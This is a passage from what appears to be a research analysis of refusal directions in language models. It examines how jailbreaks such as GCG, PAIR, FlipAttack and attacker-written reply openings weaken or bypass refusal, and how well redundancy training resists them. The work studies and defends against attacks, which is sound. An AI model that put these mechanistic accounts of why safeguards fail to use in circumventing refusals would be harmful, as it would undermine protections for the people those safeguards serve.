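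Refusal may also depend on several components within a layer. Liu and colleagues induced refusal by copying the whole residual stream at three positions in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Copying just the attention output, just the MLP output or the output of any single head had no effect. This is evidence against one small component being responsible in that experiment, but it doesn't identify the full mechanism.

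### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing test of independence would combine several controls, since each one misses some of these problems.

When random vectors are added to activations as a baseline, they should be as long as the refusal vector. Length doesn't affect ablation, so there the baseline should match how much ablating the refusal direction removes. In Qwen 2.5 14B, ablating a random direction typically removes a component only about 1.4% as long as the activation, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A fairer comparison would use directions that are unrelated to refusal but along which activations on harmful prompts have equally large components. Wollschläger and colleagues compare their directions with random vectors, but they don't state in the main text whether they matched them.

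The same ablation should leave answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The retain loss in the search by Wollschläger and colleagues already encourages this. Checking it matters most for models trained under ablation, because the ablation itself may trigger refusals in them.

Researchers should also measure how active each direction naturally is on harmful prompts and on similar harmless ones, and keep additions within that range. But natural activity isn't enough to rule out a dormant pathway. In the toy network, v is active on harmful requests because it includes h₁, even though the output doesn't depend on h₁.

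Researchers should test directions on data they did not use to find them. Repeating the search on separate prompts, with target answers produced by a different method, would show whether the same directions emerge. Estimates of a single direction will differ slightly between searches, so two directions should count as distinct only if they differ by more than that.

The most direct way to test whether a direction can sustain refusal alone is to remove all the others, then remove that direction too as a control. If the directions overlap, removing the others also removes part of the one being kept. For example, ablating (1, 0, 0) reduces (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0). Researchers should therefore report how much of the kept direction remains. Neither Wollschläger and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong include this test in their main experiments.

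## Do jailbreaks suppress all the refusal directions at once?

In the Llama 3 8B model that Coalson and Hong trained for redundancy, jailbreaks weakened all five active refusal directions together but eliminated none of them. Whether a model still refuses depends on how it combines the weakened directions.

### Measuring suppression

To measure suppression, researchers run a model on a harmful request twice, once plain and once inside a jailbreak. They then compare how strongly a direction r appears in the activations x, using the cosine similarity:

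suppression = 1 − cos(x with jailbreak, r) / cos(x without jailbreak, r)

If the cosine falls from 0.20 to 0.05, for example, the suppression is 75%.

The cosine can fall even if the component along r stays the same. Suppose r is the first axis and a plain request produces the activation (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so its cosine with r is 3/5, or 0.6. A jailbreak that adds 12 along an unrelated third axis produces (3, 4, 12), which has length 13 and a cosine of 3/13, or about 0.23. That counts as 62% suppression, although the component along r is still 3.

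Such a fall can still matter because transformers rescale the vector before each block processes it, so a component that is small relative to the whole has less influence. But this rescaling also means that a jailbreak could weaken every refusal direction at once just by adding large components in other directions.

The percentage also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Harmless requests usually have some component along a refusal direction, so a jailbreak can make a harmful request look harmless without bringing the cosine to zero. If harmful requests have a cosine of 0.10 and harmless ones 0.04, 60% suppression is enough.

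Adding any text to a prompt changes the activations, so a good comparison also includes the same request with non-jailbreak text of the same length.

The suppression percentages below are not directly comparable because Arditi et al. and Wollschläger et al. measure each layer separately at the last prompt token, while Coalson and Hong average over all layers.

### Jailbreaks on ordinary models

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a harmful request to make the model comply, in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly present with no suffix and with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

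Arditi and colleagues traced part of this fall to attention. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, these heads attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the direction. They note that the analysis covers only one model and one suffix.

If other jailbreaks work this way, independent directions may offer little protection, because the attack acts on an earlier signal that they all depend on. Suppose an attention head passes on a harm signal of 6, and two later components each write half of it along their own direction, giving each direction a strength of 3. Ablating one direction leaves the other at 3, so they pass the test for representational independence. But a jailbreak that reduces the head's signal to 2 lowers both directions to 1.

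Coalson and Hong tested a wider range of attacks:

- GCG optimises a suffix, usually a meaningless one, against the target model.
- AutoDAN evolves readable text that goes before the request.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.
- HumanJailbreaks is a collection of prompts that people shared online.
- PAP rephrases the request as a persuasive appeal.
- FlipAttack disguises the request by changing the order of its text.

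Before any training for redundancy, these attacks weakened the main refusal direction by up to 83%.

These different attacks change a model's activations in ways that overlap considerably. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the change that adding the jailbreak caused in a middle layer's activations at the end of the instruction. They call this average a jailbreak vector.

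In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. An unrelated vector for happiness was much less similar to them, as was a vector for translating the request into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak. So the jailbreak vectors don't seem to be similar just because all activations in a model point in roughly similar directions.

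Ball and colleagues also computed a difference-in-means direction, which they call "harmfulness". Adding it makes the models refuse harmless requests. In three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly in the opposite direction. The exception was MPT 7B, where the jailbreaks weakened the harmfulness direction much less.

### Does suppression explain why jailbreaks work?

A jailbreak might weaken a refusal direction as a side effect and succeed for another reason. Researchers can check this by restoring the direction and seeing whether the attack still works.

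Coalson and Hong studied a version of Gemma 2 9B hardened by augmented refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse even after the start of a harmful answer. FlipAttack succeeded 82.0% of the time both before and after the hardening. In the hardened model, it suppressed the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answer reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%.

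This is good evidence that the direction matters here, since an equally large change in a random direction had almost no effect. It doesn't prove that suppressing the direction caused the attack to succeed, because adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests too. The restored direction might have triggered a refusal whatever the prompt contained. One could test this by applying the same restoration to harmless requests in FlipAttack's format. If the model answered them normally, the restored direction would be helping it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

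FlipAttack also seems to do more than suppress this direction. When Coalson and Hong ablated refusal directions in the same hardened model without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 42.5% for the difference-in-means direction and 22.5% for a trained direction. FlipAttack produced about twice as many harmful answers as the more effective ablation, even though it leaves a little of the refusal direction in place. It may weaken other sources of refusal too, or its instructions may push the model harder to answer. Ablation might also have made some answers too poor to count as harmful, which would exaggerate the difference.

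Ball and colleagues ran a related test on jailbreaks that had already succeeded. They subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations, which should undo the change that the jailbreak makes. They then repeated this with the harmfulness direction removed from the vector. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still worked, averaged over vectors from different types:

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted, harmfulness direction removed from it |
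|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too, including GCG, whose suffixes have no obvious meaning. In every model except MPT 7B, the vectors were much less effective without the harmfulness direction. Weakening that direction therefore seems to be a large part of what the jailbreaks have in common.

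The vectors share more than the harmfulness direction, though. With that direction removed, they still stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did in all five models, and they remained almost as similar to one another as before. The remaining overlap might include suppression of other refusal directions. Ball and colleagues didn't test for this, but they acknowledge that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may miss part of how a model represents harmfulness.

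The results for Qwen1.5 14B call for some caution because subtracting jailbreak vectors also affected abilities unrelated to refusal. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points, compared with at most about 5 points for the other models.

Jailbreaks that suppress the harmfulness direction more don't reliably succeed more often. Two types, labelled "distractors" and "poems", tended to weaken the direction most, but "poems" succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. In Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play prompt called "evil confidant" weakened the direction less and succeeded more than 96% of the time. This mismatch may be partly because Ball and colleagues measured suppression only in successful attempts, so a type of jailbreak that often fails could still show strong suppression.

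They also suggest two ways a jailbreak could succeed while the model still detects harm. The model may fail to connect the harm to a refusal because its safety training didn't cover that kind of prompt, or its training to follow instructions may outweigh its training to refuse. Some failures of Coalson and Hong's own method are consistent with this. When GCG succeeded against their redundancy-trained Gemma 2 9B, the model often began to comply and then went back to refusing, which suggests that it still detected the harm in the request.

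### Can a prompt reach an independent direction?

The jailbreaks above weaken the refusal direction that is easiest to find. An additional direction would be a better safeguard if prompts couldn't affect it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether prompts could affect the first direction they found that was representationally independent of the difference in means.

They optimised inputs both to suppress this direction and to make the model answer. The inputs greatly weakened the direction on harmful requests and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

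So prompts can affect a refusal direction even when it is independent of the main one. The result also suggests that the model uses this direction when it processes text, and that the direction is not just something researchers can exploit by editing activations.

The similar success rates are weaker evidence that suppressing the direction caused the jailbreaks. The inputs were also optimised to make the model start answering, which can overcome refusal without suppressing that direction. Wollschläger and colleagues don't report how the same inputs affected the difference-in-means direction. If the inputs suppressed it too, that could explain many of the successes. Testing inputs optimised only to produce an answer would show whether they suppress the independent direction less and succeed less often.

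The experiment targeted one direction, so it doesn't show how hard it is to suppress several at once. If the directions all depend on the same earlier signal, as in the toy example above, an input that weakens that signal would weaken them all. If they depend on different features of the request, an input would have to hide or outweigh each of those features to suppress them all.

### Five directions under attack

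Coalson and Hong tracked all ten refusal directions in their redundancy-trained Llama 3 8B, using 200 harmful requests and the jailbroken versions of each. Only r₁ to r₅ could show much suppression, because the other five barely appear even when harmful requests are made without a jailbreak.

The attacks weakened the five active directions by 10% to 58%. GCG weakened all five by small, fairly similar amounts, while AutoDAN and PAIR weakened r₁ and r₂ more than the other three.

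These percentages are easier to interpret as levels. Starting from a cosine of 0.075, the middle of the five directions' range on plain harmful requests, the reported falls give approximately these values, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless requests:

| Attack and directions | Fall | Cosine under the jailbreak | Share of the gap between 0.075 and 0.03 that the fall covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, r₁ to r₅ | 10–15% | 0.064–0.068 | 17–25% |
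| AutoDAN and PAIR, r₁ and r₂ | 53–58% | 0.032–0.035 | 88–97% |
| AutoDAN and PAIR, r₃ to r₅ | 25–45% | 0.041–0.056 | 42–75% |

A suppression of 58% brings the cosine down to about 0.03, the most that harmless requests produce, so almost nothing may be left to mark the request as harmful, even though 42% of the original cosine remains. At the upper end of their range, the cosines for r₃ to r₅ fall to about 0.04, slightly above the harmless level. The last column gives upper estimates, because some directions may have cosines well below 0.03 on harmless requests.

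The even fall under GCG could simply be due to longer activations. If a suffix makes the activations 14% longer without changing their components along the five directions, every cosine falls by about 12%. Coalson and Hong don't report the components or the lengths separately, so we can't tell whether GCG acts on the refusal directions at all in this model.

The larger drops under PAIR may partly reflect a change in the request itself. PAIR often turns a request into a fictional scenario, and the answer may then be less closely tied to the original harmful aim. If the new prompt asks for something milder, the refusal directions should appear less strongly. This explanation doesn't apply in the same way to GCG, which leaves the request intact and adds text after it.

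### From "simultaneously" to "fully"

In the abstract of their paper's first version, Coalson and Hong claim that the trained models have several refusal directions that jailbreaks "cannot suppress simultaneously". They changed this to "cannot fully suppress" in the revised abstract but kept the earlier wording in the introduction. If "suppress" means "weaken", their measurements contradict the first claim, because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each weakened all five directions at the same time.

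The body of the paper argues that no attack suppresses all the directions at once because some always remain active enough to enforce refusal. The new wording fits the measurements better but is a much weaker claim. The attacks on ordinary models didn't fully suppress the main refusal direction either, and the largest fall was 83%. FlipAttack left 3.6% of the direction in the hardened Gemma 2 9B and still succeeded 82.0% of the time, so a direction can partly survive and be too weak to make the model refuse.

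The measurements are also averages over many requests, so they may not show whether a jailbreak suppresses all the directions at once on a given request. Suppose a jailbreak completely suppresses all five directions on 40% of requests and leaves them unchanged on the rest. Each direction's average then falls by 40%, which looks like moderate suppression on every request. Ruling this out would require measuring how often all five cosines fall to the harmless level on the same request.

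Another problem is that nearly all of the measured attacks failed. Against the redundancy-trained Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on two of the 200 requests (1.0%), PAIR on three (1.5%) and AutoDAN on none. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the averages about what happens when a jailbreak succeeds. AutoDAN had no success against the original Llama 3 8B either, so its failure here isn't evidence that the additional directions helped.

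The redundancy-trained Gemma 2 9B would be more useful for studying how jailbreaks succeed than a model chosen for its low attack success rate, because FlipAttack still succeeded against it on 21.5% of requests, giving 43 successes to compare with 157 failures. If all the active directions fell close to the level seen on harmless requests in the successes but not in the failures, that would suggest the attack succeeds by suppressing them all at once. If the directions looked much the same in both groups, the attack would probably be working in some other way.

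Even in the failed attacks, the directions that remain active may not be why the model refuses. The unidentified mechanism that prevents harmful answers when all ten directions are ablated could also cause the refusals under a jailbreak. Ablating r₃ to r₅ during an AutoDAN or PAIR attack would test this. A sharp rise in the attack success rate would mean that the surviving directions had been causing the refusals, while a rate that stayed near zero would mean that they contributed little.

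Coalson and Hong also don't report how jailbreaks affect the new refusal direction that a fresh search found in the final model. That direction may matter more than the original ten.

### When partial suppression is enough

Coalson and Hong's argument assumes that a few surviving directions can sustain refusal, but whether they can depends on how the model combines them. Suppose five directions each contribute 1 on a plain harmful request. One possible rule is that the model refuses if the contributions total at least 3. Another is that it refuses if any single contribution is at least 0.5.

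A jailbreak with effects like those of AutoDAN and PAIR might weaken two directions by 55% and three by 35%, leaving a total of 2 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.65 = 2.85.

| Condition | Contributions | Refusal needs a total of at least 3 | Refusal needs one contribution of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Refuses (total 5) | Refuses |
| Two directions ablated | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Refuses (total 3) | Refuses |
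| Four directions ablated | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Complies (total 1) | Refuses |
| Jailbreak weakens two by 55% and three by 35% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | Complies (total 2.85) | Refuses |
| Jailbreak weakens all five by 55% | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | Complies (total 2.25) | Complies |

Under the first rule, the model still refuses after losing any two of the five directions completely, but not after a partial loss spread over all five. It would therefore look fail-closed in tests that ablate one or two directions, even though a jailbreak could stop it from refusing without fully suppressing any direction.

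Under the second rule, any one direction can sustain refusal alone, which is closer to what Coalson and Hong are aiming for. Refusal then survives the uneven jailbreak and even the loss of four directions. But it fails if a jailbreak pushes every direction below its threshold at the same time, which in this example requires suppressing each one by only a little over 50%.

The redundancy-trained Llama 3 8B doesn't follow either rule exactly, because it rarely gives harmful answers even with all ten known directions ablated. Partially suppressing those directions could still be more dangerous than removing them completely. As discussed earlier, complete ablation may itself trigger refusal, and a jailbreak that lowers the components to values typical of harmless requests wouldn't necessarily do the same.

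This would be simple to test without any jailbreak. Instead of removing the whole component in the subspace of the known directions, one could remove a fraction s of it:

x′ = x − s Q Qᵀ x

The columns of Q are the orthonormal basis from the joint ablation described earlier. Setting s to 1 gives the full ablation that Coalson and Hong used, and setting it to 0.5 halves every component in the subspace. If harmful answers were more common at intermediate values of s than at 1, the 1% result for full ablation would overstate the model's robustness to the kind of suppression that jailbreaks cause.

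## Does a model with independent refusal directions resist jailbreaks?

The models that Coalson and Hong trained for redundancy resist most jailbreaks, but redundancy and robustness don't always occur together. Some other models resist jailbreaks well even though ablating one direction disables much of their refusal. Conversely, the redundancy-trained Llama 3 8B answers most harmful requests if an attacker writes the first few words of its reply.

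### Five models and six attacks

Coalson and Hong trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B for redundancy. They tested each model against the six jailbreaks described earlier, using 200 harmful requests per model, or 100 for GCG on Qwen because GCG is slow. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searched for new prompts against each trained model. The other three attacks used fixed templates or rewrote the request without feedback from the model.

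They compared their method with four others. Augmented refusal training, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and DeepRefusal have come up before. The fourth, latent adversarial training (LAT), disturbs a model's activations to push it towards harmful answers and then trains it to resist the disturbance. These are the averages over the five models:

| Training method | Attack success rate, six jailbreaks | Compliance, ordinary requests | Compliance, harmless requests that look harmful |
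|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 28.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Coalson and Hong | 1.64% | 97.5% | 79.6% |
| LAT | 2.08% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.25% | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| CAT | 4.53% | 94.7% | 46.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.11% | 96.8% | 58.8% |

All five methods greatly reduce attack success, and the top two are close. To test the differences, Coalson and Hong resampled the requests 10,000 times and recomputed the averages. Their method averaged 0.44 percentage points better than LAT, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The models and attacks stayed the same, so the test doesn't measure how much the ranking depends on them.

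Resistance depends heavily on the attack. PAIR succeeds on an average of 2.3% of requests against the redundancy-trained models and 9.3% against the LAT models. The other five attacks combined succeed on 1.5% of requests against the redundancy-trained models and 0.6% against the LAT models. Most of that gap comes from FlipAttack, which succeeds on 21.5% of requests against the redundancy-trained Gemma 2 9B. Without that result, the two methods tie at about 0.7% on those five attacks, so redundancy training's overall lead comes from its results against PAIR.

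An outlier also skews the figure for augmented refusal training. The method barely helped Gemma 2 9B, where attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time, but the attack success rate averaged 4.0% on the other four models.

Coalson and Hong's method has a clearer advantage in compliance with harmless requests. A model can lower its attack success rate just by refusing more of everything, and on average every method made the models refuse more harmless requests. Coalson and Hong's method led to the fewest of these refusals. It also reduced general accuracy only slightly, from 63.4% to 62.9%.

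The last column of the table needs some caution, though, because it comes from only 50 requests per model, from a test set called XSTest. Redundancy training used 200 other XSTest requests, which may give it an advantage over any method trained without them. The drop in requests answered also varied between models. Llama 2 7B answered 72% of these requests before redundancy training and 46% after.

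The way Coalson and Hong chose which training round to keep may also have helped a little. Their held-out tests used every attack except GCG. They prepared those attacks against the original model, so the choice couldn't overfit to prompts optimised against the final one, but it could still favour versions that happen to do well against these kinds of attack.

### Repeated attempts and a newer model

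An average success rate of 1.64% doesn't mean that a persistent attacker fails 98% of the time. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 7,200 attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9999^7200 ≈ 0.51

Coalson and Hong tested this kind of persistence with Best-of-N, an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works. After up to 7,200 attempts per request, the success rates were:

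| Training method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 98% | 82% |
| Coalson and Hong | 14% | 12% |
| LAT | 20% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 24% | 8% |
| CAT | 22% | 48% |
| Augmented refusal training | 58% | 12% |

Redundancy training helps a lot here, but it is the best method on only one of the two models. The rates are also about ten times the two models' averages under the six main jailbreaks, which were 1.0% and 1.1%.

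They also tested a more recent model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, comparing their method only with DeepRefusal. The average attack success rate fell from 46.0% to 1.9% with redundancy training and to 0.7% with DeepRefusal. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless requests that look harmful, while the redundancy-trained model answered all of them. The difference in attack success between the two methods came mostly from GCG, which succeeded on five of 50 requests against the redundancy-trained model and two of 50 against the DeepRefusal model.

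### How much of this comes from redundancy?

Redundancy training also gives a model thousands of extra examples of refusals, which could lower the attack success rate even if the model develops no backup mechanisms.

In Coalson and Hong's tests on Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of the four attacks that worked best on the original model fell from 54.8% before training to 1.2% by the seventh round. Each round removes another direction, so the drop is consistent with the idea that more directions make a model more robust. But each round also adds more refusal training, which could also explain the drop.

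The control variant from earlier, which removes only the newest direction in each round, is a better comparison. Its attack success rate on Gemma 2 2B was about five times the main method's. The main method averages 1.7% on these four attacks, so the variant's rate must be roughly 8%.

Joint ablation during training therefore makes the model harder to jailbreak, but the variant had already eliminated about 85% of the successful attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the same variant gave harmful answers to 97% of requests once its ten directions were removed. If it behaves similarly on Gemma 2 2B, most of the protection against jailbreaks came from training that left the model without working backups.

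### Resisting jailbreaks with one weak point

The results for LAT make the same point more directly. Coalson and Hong searched for refusal directions in four of the LAT models and ablated each one separately, with no jailbreak. Their own Gemma 2 9B is in the last row for comparison:

| Model | Attack success rate, six jailbreaks | Difference-in-means direction ablated | Trained direction ablated |
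|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 2.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, LAT | 3.3% | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAT | 1.3% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, LAT | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, redundancy training | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a single ablation makes the LAT model answer more than half of the harmful requests, yet jailbreaks almost always fail against it. Both versions of Gemma 2 9B withstand these ablations, but the redundancy-trained one is slightly more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

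A model can resist jailbreaks with a single refusal direction if that direction is strong enough to survive being weakened. Suppose refusal needs a total score of at least 3, and compare one direction that contributes 10 with five directions that contribute 1 each:

| Condition | One direction of strength 10 | Five directions of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Refuses (score 10) | Refuses (score 5) |
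| One direction ablated | Complies (score 0) | Refuses (score 4) |
| Jailbreak halves every direction | Refuses (score 5) | Complies (score 2.5) |

The first model fails the ablation test and passes the jailbreak test, and the second does the opposite. A user who can only send text can't perform the ablation, so the first model's weakness matters mainly when people can edit its activations or weights.

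*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives some evidence that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrates refusal in fewer directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, computed the difference in activations within each pair, and looked for the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained with LAT, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original model.

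After each model's own refusal direction was ablated, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original model refused 20.4%, and a third version, adversarially trained on its input vectors instead, refused 38.1%. Ablating the LAT model's direction also disabled refusal more effectively than ablating the original's, even in the other models.

This could explain the weak point in Llama 3 8B, but there is little evidence for it. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues studied only Llama 2 7B, whose LAT version was hard to disable by ablation in Coalson and Hong's tests. The two groups also used different forms of LAT. Abbas and colleagues disturbed the activations at one early layer, while the form Coalson and Hong tested uses disturbances meant to produce specific harmful answers.

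### When an attacker begins the reply

Chat models write one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the reply so far. Some interfaces let users write the opening of the reply, and anyone running an open model can do the same. If that opening agrees to a harmful request, the model may continue from there.

Coalson and Hong tested attacks that start the model's reply with 5 to 25 agreeable tokens. Across the five models and all these lengths, attack success averaged 49.6% before redundancy training and 21.7% after. After training, it never exceeded 5.5% in the Gemma and Qwen models, but it was between 83.5% and 87.5% in Llama 3 8B.

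This Llama 3 8B model is still easy to attack in another way, even though the evidence of redundancy is strongest for it. It keeps refusing with all ten known directions ablated, and its average attack success rate under the six jailbreaks is 0.5%, the lowest of any model.

Having several independent refusal directions may not protect a model against an agreeable opening, because this attack can work without weakening any of them. Suppose the directions push towards refusal with a total strength of 5, and the model's tendency to answer has a strength of 2. The model refuses because the push towards refusal is stronger. If the opening raises the tendency to answer to 8, the model complies even though every refusal direction is still at full strength.

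*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found evidence for this kind of explanation, mostly in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In a transformer, activations on the prompt can't depend on later tokens, so starting the model's reply for it doesn't change them. Kwon trained a simple classifier on these activations to score how harmful a request is. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, starting the reply reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests, so the model still represented them as harmful while answering them.

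Kwon then blocked the early part of the model's continuation from attending to the supplied opening. This raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while the rate was 1% when a similar amount of attention to other tokens was blocked. So attention to the opening partly explains the low refusal rate, though most replies still weren't refusals when it was blocked.

In the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, blocking attention to the opening reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. This version has no trained refusal mechanism that the block could have restored, so the opening must work largely through the ordinary tendency of language models to continue a text consistently. Safety training affects what the model does if that tendency weakens.

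Extra refusal directions could still help by adding to the total push towards refusing. When Kwon used a weaker form of the attack, requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to get a refusal. But Kwon didn't test redundancy-trained models, so we don't know whether this explains the failures of Llama 3 8B, or why the Gemma and Qwen models do so much better.

Training the model to refuse partway through a reply is a more direct remedy. DeepRefusal and augmented refusal training both do this, whereas Coalson and Hong train only on refusals that start at the first token. They acknowledge that some models may need the extra training, but they don't report how the rival methods perform on this attack.

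### Failures with a common cause

Several directions protect a model best when they fail on different requests. Suppose five refusal directions each fail on 20% of jailbroken requests, and any one of them is enough for refusal. If the failures are statistically independent, all five fail together on

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03% of requests. Now suppose half of each direction's failures come from a shared cause, such as the model mistaking the request for a harmless one. The shared cause disables all five directions on 10% of requests. On the remaining 90%, each direction must fail about 11% of the time to bring its total to 20%, so the chance that all five fail is

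0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.10

Joint failure is now about 300 times as common. Adding another five directions with the same weakness would leave the joint failure rate at about 10%. Attackers can push the rate above this estimate by looking for prompts that trigger the shared cause.

Tests of representational independence can't detect the problem, as the earlier example of two directions fed by one harm signal showed.

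There is good evidence that real models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. When the models wrongly answered a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the models answered.

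The models therefore seem to detect harm by the end of the instruction and determine over the next few tokens whether to refuse or answer. Consistent with this, leaving out the template tokens after the instruction reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Llama 3 8B refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. In Llama 2 7B, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

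To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the directions have different roles, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Adding the refusal direction may favour the word "No" whatever the model has judged, which could hide any increase in how harmful the model judges a request to be.

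Jailbreaks can interfere before or after this judgement. Zhao and colleagues took jailbreaks that had succeeded and checked whether the activations at the end of the instruction were still closer to those on harmful requests than to those on harmless ones. The table gives the share that were:

| Model | Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
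| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

With GCG, the models nearly always still registered the requests as harmful, so the attack must have worked at a later stage. Backup refusal directions might help against GCG if the attack doesn't suppress them too. With persuasive rewording, the models registered 25% to 58% of the successful requests as harmless. In those cases, refusal directions that depend on the model registering harm would not activate, however many there were. As with PAIR, some of these cases may not be mistakes, because the reworded request may be less harmful than the original.

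Language can have a similar effect. *Minionese* tested translated harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. The model failed to refuse about 8% of them in languages with plenty of training data and over 70% in languages with much less. In many of the languages with less data, a classifier could still detect harm in the activations, but the activations didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger refusal. Rewriting some languages in a different script caused the representation of harm itself to break down. The refusal mechanism was intact in both cases, but the input didn't activate it.

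Some failures of the redundancy-trained models look like this too. Coalson and Hong found that when PAIR succeeded against Gemma 2 9B, the model had missed the harm implied by a disguised request. FlipAttack is harder to explain, because it often succeeded when the model had unscrambled the request. The model may recover the meaning too late for its usual judgement of harm to reach the refusal directions. In the version of Gemma 2 9B with augmented refusal training, restoring the refusal direction stopped the attack, which suggests that the later steps towards refusal still worked in that version. Coalson and Hong don't report the same experiment on the redundancy-trained version.

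Other kinds of training can avoid this failure, so the 21.5% isn't inevitable with this model. FlipAttack never succeeded against the LAT and DeepRefusal versions of Gemma 2 9B, and succeeded 6.0% of the time against the CAT version. Backup directions at the refusal stage may need to be combined with training that helps the model recognise disguised requests.

### Attacks and models still untested

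Coalson and Hong's robustness results are stronger than results from only replaying old jailbreaks, because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR adapted their prompts to each trained model. But these attacks search for any prompt that produces a harmful answer. They may weaken several refusal directions, but they don't use knowledge of where those directions are. The paper reports no attack designed to suppress the whole set, which would most directly test whether prompts can overcome the redundancy.

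In related areas, adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than non-adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks nearly doubled average attack success against a set of injection defences on one model, from 21.7% to 41.8%.

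The tests also cover a narrow range of models. All six, including Granite, are open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model. Coalson and Hong excluded models trained to reason before answering, partly because few jailbreaks and benchmarks exist for them. They note that reasoning training might produce different refusal mechanisms, such as nonlinear ones, so their method may not apply directly to those models.

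More capable models could also be easier to attack in some ways. Coalson and Hong suggest that FlipAttack worked well on Gemma 2 9B because a larger model is better at unscrambling the request. Their largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, doesn't fit that pattern after redundancy training, when the attack succeeded on only 3.0% of requests. But the attack succeeded on 61.0% of requests to the original Qwen model, compared with 21.0% for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.
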